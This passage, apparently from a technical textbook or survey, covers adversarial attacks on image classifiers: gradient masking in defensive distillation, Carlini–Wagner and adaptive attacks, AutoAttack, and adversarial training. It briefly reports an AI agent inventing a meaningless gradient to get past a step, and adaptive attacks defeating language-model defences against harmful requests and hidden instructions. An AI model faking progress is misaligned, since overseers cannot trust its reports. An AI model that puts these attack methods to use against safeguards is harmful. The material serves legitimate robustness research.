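| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, but the gradients almost disappeared. At T = 100, their average size was below 10<sup>−40</sup> for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But their software stored numbers in 32 bits, a format that loses precision below about 10<sup>−38</sup>, so these gradients were at the limit of what the computer could represent.

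### Why the gradient vanished

The argument about lower sensitivity holds only if the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, and when the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can only do this by making its logits about 100 times as large. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

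The softmax turns large logits into tiny gradients. With y as the correct class, the input gradient of the usual loss is

g = sum over every other class j of p<sub>j</sub> (∇z<sub>j</sub> − ∇z<sub>y</sub>)

Each term contains the probability of a wrong class, so if all those probabilities round to zero, the gradient does too. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other, and this lead shrinks by 2 for each unit the input moves in the worst direction. Suppose also that distillation multiplies every logit by 100.

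| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct logit | 4 | 400 |
| Loss of lead per unit of distance | 2 | 200 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.018 | 2 × 10<sup>−174</sup> |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.036 | 4 × 10<sup>−172</sup>, stored as 0 |

The two networks give the same answer on every input, and the boundary is equally close in both. But the distilled network's gradient is too small for a 32-bit number, which cannot hold a positive value much below 10<sup>−45</sup>, so backpropagation returns zero. This happens whenever the largest logit leads the others by more than about 104. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before applying the softmax, the gradient is 0.036 again.

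Carlini and Wagner made this change and two smaller ones to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time on an undistilled network, but they note that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

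That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) defended the technique with results for the fast gradient sign method. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test digits against the ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100. A zero gradient would account for this, since it gives the attack no direction. But when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, the fast gradient sign method still failed, and they could not explain why. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and his co-authors later extended defensive distillation to address its numerical instabilities.

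### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed a stronger attack. Like the one by Szegedy and colleagues, it is a targeted, minimum-norm attack that replaces the constraint on the answer with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The main difference is the choice of f. With t as the target class and x′ as the altered picture,

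f(x′) = max(M(x′) − z<sub>t</sub>(x′), −κ)

where M is the largest logit of any class other than t. The value of f is positive while another class leads. With κ = 0, it reaches zero when the target draws level, and from then on the attack only tries to shrink the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. Because f uses the logits directly, large logits do not flatten it. For the distilled network in the two-class example, f starts at 400 and falls by 200 per unit of distance.

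Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on MNIST, with randomly chosen targets. The logit difference always succeeded. The same difference computed from probabilities succeeded 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how they kept the pixels within the valid range. The usual loss also succeeded every time, but needed perturbations about a quarter larger.

The constant c explains much of this gap. If c is too small, the perturbation stays short but the attack never reaches the target, and if it is too large, the attack reaches the target with little limit on the perturbation's length. For a loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2<sup>−20</sup> near the original picture and 2<sup>−1</sup> at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original picture was therefore about half a million times too large by the end.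 With the logit difference, one value can work throughout. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

They also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. PGD moves a pixel back whenever it leaves that range, which can disrupt optimisers that base each step on earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner instead used a change of variables:

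x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub> = ½(tanh(w<sub>i</sub>) + 1)

The attack searches over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every choice of w gives a valid picture and the optimiser can use any value of w. At the end, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary digital picture. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only if the rounded picture still got the target label.

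They built versions for two other norms. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one coordinate while the change to another grows. The L-infinity version therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it. The L0 version minimises the number of altered pixels by running the L2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freezing the pixel that contributed least to the result.

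All three versions succeeded on 100% of the test images for both distilled and undistilled networks. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for a random target class, with distillation at T = 100.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

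Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 perturbations nearly doubled in length, but their new length of 0.60 still corresponds to a typical change of about three brightness steps out of 255. Raising the temperature did not help either. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and average L2 distance was −0.05. The average L-infinity change on the distilled MNIST network was 0.18, well within the 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed, so the fast gradient sign method had mostly failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

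Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradient. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. With the confidence parameter κ set to 40, practically all of them transferred. κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

### Seven of nine defences at one conference

Distillation was one case of a common problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design keeps an attacker from getting a useful gradient. They found three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

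Shattered gradients come from a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5 and stays there under any tiny change, so its derivative is zero. The attacker can run the defence unchanged on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation of the rounding step on the backward pass, a technique Athalye and colleagues named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The simplest approximation is to treat rounding as if it changed nothing, because the rounded picture is close to the original. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the unrounded one. If the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, a few small steps take it from 0.52 past 0.55, where it rounds to 0.6. The forward pass has to keep the real defence, because when Athalye and colleagues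 used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely.

A defence produces stochastic gradients when it transforms the picture at random or randomises the network, so that each run gives a different gradient. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs to estimate the direction that increases the average loss.

Vanishing or exploding gradients often occur when a defence passes the picture through a long optimisation loop before classifying it. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies so many factors that the gradient becomes unusably small or large. To avoid this, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, writes the picture as h(z), and searches over z. Since the loop doesn't change h(z), the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through it.

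With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%, within the budgets the defences' designers had chosen. The seventh kept 55%. They report that its underlying principle gives 0% accuracy, but that imperfections in the actual system made the ideal attack fail. The other two of the nine defences did not obfuscate gradients. Both trained the network on adversarial examples, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the second against an attack with about half the budget.

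Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that a defender can check for. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, the attack is flawed. Two other symptoms are that one large gradient step works better than many small ones, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A fourth is that a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Defensive distillation had this fourth symptom, because examples transferred from an ordinary network fooled it when the earlier white-box attacks could not.

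### Attacks that use only the answers

Black-box attacks work on such defences because a defence that spoils backpropagation still has to give answers, and the answers depend on the input. If the scores are visible, the attacker can use the pixel-by-pixel estimate described earlier, known as a finite difference. A common form changes each coordinate in both directions:

g<sub>i</sub> ≈ [loss(x + h e<sub>i</sub>) − loss(x − h e<sub>i</sub>)] / 2h

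Here h is a small step and e<sub>i</sub> is a change of 1 in coordinate i alone. This takes two queries per coordinate, or 301,056 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. To save queries, the attacker can draw a list u of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute

u · [loss(x + hu) − loss(x − hu)] / 2h

The fraction measures the slope in the direction u. For small h, the average of this expression over many random draws approaches the gradient, and a rough estimate from far fewer queries may be enough for an attack.

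The size of h matters when a defence has shattered the gradient. In the rounding example, h = 0.1 moves the pixel from 0.52 to 0.62 and 0.42, which round to 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier receives two different inputs, so the finite difference measures a slope that backpropagation missed. The finite difference would not help against a distilled network that reports only rounded probabilities, because those probabilities stay at 1 and 0 until the input is very close to the boundary.

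Decision-based attacks avoid that problem by using only the label. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a 2018 method that starts from an input in another class and moves to the decision boundary in small steps. To find the boundary on a line between two pictures with different labels, the attacker can query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. Twenty queries locate a boundary to within a millionth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small sideways steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original without restoring the correct label. In the two-class example, the attack works equally well on both networks because they give the same label everywhere.

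A third option is to train a substitute model on the target's outputs, as Biggio and colleagues did against PDF detectors. The substitute has no rounding step or oversized logits, so backpropagation works on it normally. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) uses substitutes specifically against defences that obfuscate gradients. The attack works only if inputs that fool the substitute transfer to the target, so its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust.

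### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

After these results, researchers began to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences evaluated this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading conferences. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model.

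The attacks needed no new techniques. They were simpler than those in the original evaluations and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is of little use. The designers intended this to stop gradient attacks. When a loss was hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes found black-box attacks more effective than gradient attacks, even though they had the weights.

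In other cases the gradient was usable, but the loss was a poor measure of the attack's success. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, one altered picture gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The model still classifies this picture correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another picture gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, so the model gets it wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises this loss selects the first picture, however good its optimiser is. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a "consistent" loss, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

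Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Tramèr and colleagues got past several of these by choosing an unaltered picture from another class and searching for a perturbation that made the network's internal values match that picture's. They also found that many defences combined with training on adversarial examples did worse than that training alone. If the attack used during training is too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

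Tramèr and colleagues claim that the evaluations of the thirteen defences had not established robustness, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A fixed package of attacks such as AutoAttack can expose many weak defences, but it does not adapt its loss to each new defence. The problem has since recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), strong adaptive attacks defeated all 12 tested defences against harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in text.

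### Can AI agents do the attacking?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test whether AI agents that read papers and write code can automate this work. They started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed these to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it depended on outdated software, but they got the defences from 46 papers working, in 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

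For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It must return altered versions of the pictures that stay within the budget, and it may use any method to produce them. The attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals, which a program can check.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps and had the agent complete them in order. The best agent on the real-world defences, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

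| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a fast gradient sign attack | 13 |
| Extend it to many steps | 11 |

The agents failed most often at the start, before they had attacked anything. They broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. Obfuscated gradients caused trouble at the later steps. In one case, an agent got past a step that had no derivative by making up a gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction. When an obfuscated gradient stopped the final attack from making progress, the agents never found the right fix.

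The 11 successes are 21% of the real-world defences. The same model broke 13 of the 24 course exercises (54%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 (75%) but did worse on the real-world defences. Carlini and colleagues added newer models in the version published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real-world defences, and their strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training, but giving the agent the attack paper did not raise its success rate much.

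These scores are from 2025 models, and agents have improved a lot since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

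## Training CIFAR-10 classifiers on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. The two conference defences that did not hide their gradients used this method. It has withstood later attacks designed for it, and most progress on CIFAR-10 builds on it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a single formula that contains both the attacker's problem and the defender's:

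minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the fixed-budget attack on one picture. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss small under that attack. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget usually written 8/255. One step of training then works as follows:

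1. Take a small batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
3. Run seven steps of PGD with the weights fixed, changing each colour value by 2/255 at a time to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels, and backpropagate it to get the gradient for the weights.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce this loss.

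The attack has to be rerun each time an image comes up again, because the weights have changed. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so this procedure takes eight such passes where ordinary training takes one. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, give the rule of thumb that training with K attack steps takes roughly K times as much computation.

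Training with a single fast-gradient-sign step takes less computation than training with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails when the allowed perturbation is large. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network overfits to them, and PGD still defeats it.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the most damaging perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. At an exact maximum, a small shift in the most damaging perturbation has almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient computed there is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition is met here, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

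Because PGD only approximates the worst-case loss, successful training also doesn't guarantee that the classifier resists every allowed perturbation. If the true worst-case loss on a picture is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half, and no allowed perturbation can change the answer. But PGD may miss the maximum, so a picture where the highest loss it found was 0.5 could still have an allowed perturbation that raises the loss to 3.

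Mądry and colleagues looked for such hidden peaks by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist.

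The size of the network also mattered. A small MNIST network that could learn the digits under ordinary training gave the same answer to every picture when trained against PGD. The CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the standard version. It classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. When the test pictures were attacked, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against one fast-gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

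### Four attacks with fixed settings

A network's robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and for years the designers of each defence chose the attack used to test it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced that choice with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with the same settings for every model.

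Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the whole budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

One version of APGD maximises the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that large logits cannot flatten. If z<sub>y</sub> is the correct logit, z<sub>r</sub> its largest rival, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest logits overall, the basic form of this loss is

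DLR = −(z<sub>y</sub> − z<sub>r</sub>) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss equals −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly did, leaves the loss at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of the loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, checks the model's scores and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

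Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models that always give the same answer for the same input. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The results for three CIFAR-10 defences show why the package needs different kinds of attack. One is k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues also broke. Another is bilateral adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training meant to be faster.

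| Accuracy under attack | Mądry and colleagues | Bilateral training | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 47.04% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| APGD, usual loss | 44.75% | 59.09% | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 44.28% | 33.61% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 31.19% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 64.22% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 29.35% | 18.50% |

FAB left the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square Attack worked best on that model because it needs no gradient. Against bilateral training, the results from Square Attack and from the usual loss would both have supported the designers' claim. Mądry's network lost only three points, which fits the conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient attack.

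Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger attacks have since lowered some of the accuracies it measured. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one run of APGD reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All under attack to 7.40%.

### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on published models and also records lower accuracies found by attacks designed for a particular model. The table shows some of the main advances on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy.

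| Year | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No attacked pictures | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

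Most of these gains came with more data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 entry, used an ordinary classifier to label extra photographs and then ran adversarial training on them. Later teams replaced the photographs with pictures from generative models, which can produce as many as the training needs.

The network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) was still in first place in April 2026. A later entry, MeanSparse, added a filtering step to the same network and scored 75.28% on AutoAttack. But when attackers used a smooth approximation of the filter on the backward pass, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the filter.

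### Forecasts from larger models and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could raise the figure. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

loss = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. They also let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resembled real ones.

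The formula suggested that the 2023 leader was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, so they used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network took more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations to train, partly because the ten-step attack made each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

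If the curve continues, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or around 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This forecast extends the curve to nearly a billion times more computation than the best network used, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. It is better evidence that scaling up these methods is impractical than that the limit is exactly 90%.

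Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether their best network's remaining errors were due to the network or to the attacked pictures themselves. AutoAttack had made the network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in their label. About 39% of the invalid pictures appeared to show an object of a different class, and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network.

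If people could classify all the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but three raters from one research team are a very small sample. The comparison also favours the humans, because the attack computed its perturbations to fool the network, not people. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its failures are on pictures with a recognisable object.

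In a study with a much broader range of attacks, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 ImageNet classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They did not limit the size of the changes. Their tests included coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and similar damage, and artistic versions of the same object. Averaged over these tests, the share of correct answers that an attack turned into errors followed

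attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives an attack success rate of about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, a drop of 13 points for 18,000 times as much data. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points, although the larger models also tended to have more training data. DINOv2, trained on a smaller but carefully selected dataset, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. These percentages are not comparable with those on RobustBench, where the attacker computes a perturbation for each picture, but both studies found that robustness improves slowly with scale and that data quality matters.

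### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

RobustBench lists ordinary accuracy next to robust accuracy, but a reader also needs to know how accurate a similar network is without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked this up for the leaderboard's models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' ordinary accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of standard networks with the same or a similar architecture. The gap was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

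Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. One strong input feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Many other features are weak. Each is ηy plus noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

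Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03 and p is 0.95. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature until its mean is −0.03y, which lowers the accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but the attacker cannot change its sign.

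Adversarial training would make a linear classifier stop using the weak features here. A positive weight w on one of them moves the score 0.03w towards the correct class on average, but lets the attacker move it back by 0.06w, so training pushes w towards zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy affects every classifier, linear or not. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attack budget is at least 2η, robust accuracy cannot exceed δp/(1 − p). In this example, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

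The proof relies on classes that overlap once the attacker has moved the weak features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues in response that real image classes are much better separated. If all pictures from different classes are more than 2ε apart, no image can be within ε of two pictures from different classes. A classifier can then give every image within ε of a picture that picture's label, and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

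Other replies attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, in linear regression, adding unlabelled data by the 2019 leaderboard entry's method removes the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both ordinary and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set.

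Ordinary and robust accuracy on the leaderboard have risen together since 2017, which supports this explanation. The 2024 leader's ordinary accuracy of 93.68% is only about two points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel lists for comparable ordinary networks. However, those networks were trained without the leader's 300 million extra pictures, so training on attacked images may lower ordinary accuracy by more than this gap.

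Training may also fail to find an accurate, robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one small input coordinate always gives the label. A learner can pick up that rule from little data and reach 100% accuracy on unattacked inputs, but an attacker can flip the sign. The remaining coordinates, each +1 or −1, also determine the label, through a function that can be arbitrary. A robust classifier exists, but it has to compute that function, and examples of some combinations give no information about the labels of the others. With 30 such coordinates, there are about a billion combinations to learn.

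### Changes that the budget leaves out

Accuracy measured at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm applies only to perturbations within that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on perturbations of up to 0.3 in the same norm, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it with slightly larger ones. The network kept good accuracy under fairly large L2 perturbations, but they tested this only with PGD, which may have missed stronger attacks.

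Rotations and colour shifts usually fall far outside this budget. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which small rotations and shifts in position fooled leading classifiers. They also cite an experiment in which changing images' hue and saturation, but not their brightness, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Training a classifier on images altered in one way may not help it with images altered in another. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained ImageNet classifiers on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers could then handle patterns with new shapes, but not new colours. People classified such pictures correctly more than 93% of the time, even at the hardest setting.

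MultiRobustBench, a benchmark from 2023, tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where their average accuracy across attacks had improved. Taking the worst result from 180 settings is a severe test, but an attacker may also be able to choose the attack that works best.

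Johnson and Rim, by contrast, argue that the customary budgets are too large, well beyond the imperceptible changes that were the original reason for studying adversarial examples. A change of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of about 1.7, or roughly 6% of the length of a typical picture. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 length of only 0.33 to reach a random target class on an undefended network. Johnson and Rim's own training method, which they tested only on MNIST, matches three-step PGD training for perturbations of up to 2% of the picture's length but does worse at larger ones. A defence may therefore rank poorly at 8/255 and still protect against the smallest perturbations.

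The final accuracy also doesn't show how many steps the attack needed. Two networks can have the same final accuracy even if one fails at the first step and the other only near the end. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded all 20 steps of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The number of steps before failure separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but the rise in the loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. A smooth loss curve during an attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence works.

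## The experiment with mislabelled images: do the perturbations carry real information?

In Tsipras and colleagues' two-class problem, many weak features together predicted the label well, but a small perturbation could reverse them all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that real photographs contain such features too. If so, an adversarial perturbation adds a genuine sign of another class, which people don't notice but which helps a network classify ordinary pictures. The researchers tested this by training networks on attacked pictures with the wrong labels.

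### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

On CIFAR-10, the experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training pictures and their correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD on the picture, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the classifier choose the target class.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
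5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
6. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test pictures.

The budget allows a typical change of about two brightness steps out of 255, so a cat in the new training set still looks like a cat, although its label may be "deer". In the random scheme, Ilyas and colleagues drew each target at random from all the classes. In the fixed scheme, they used the next class in the list as the target, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

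| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed scheme is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible objects would label cats "deer" and get every test picture wrong. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects.

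The result changed when step 1 used an adversarially trained classifier, which small perturbations rarely fool. With fixed targets, the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted class for 65.5%. These perturbations contained little that the network could use, so it learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels.

### Filtering the features in a dataset

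In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove some features from the training pictures and keep others. Let g(x) be the list of numbers in a trained network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the logits. For each training picture x, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and used gradient descent to solve

minimise over x′: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

They gave the result x′ the label of x. The starting picture is unrelated to that label, so the useful information in x′ should come mainly from features that the trained network uses. They called the new dataset "robust" when g came from an adversarially trained network and "non-robust" when it came from an ordinary one. They then trained new networks on both datasets without attacks.

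| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 |
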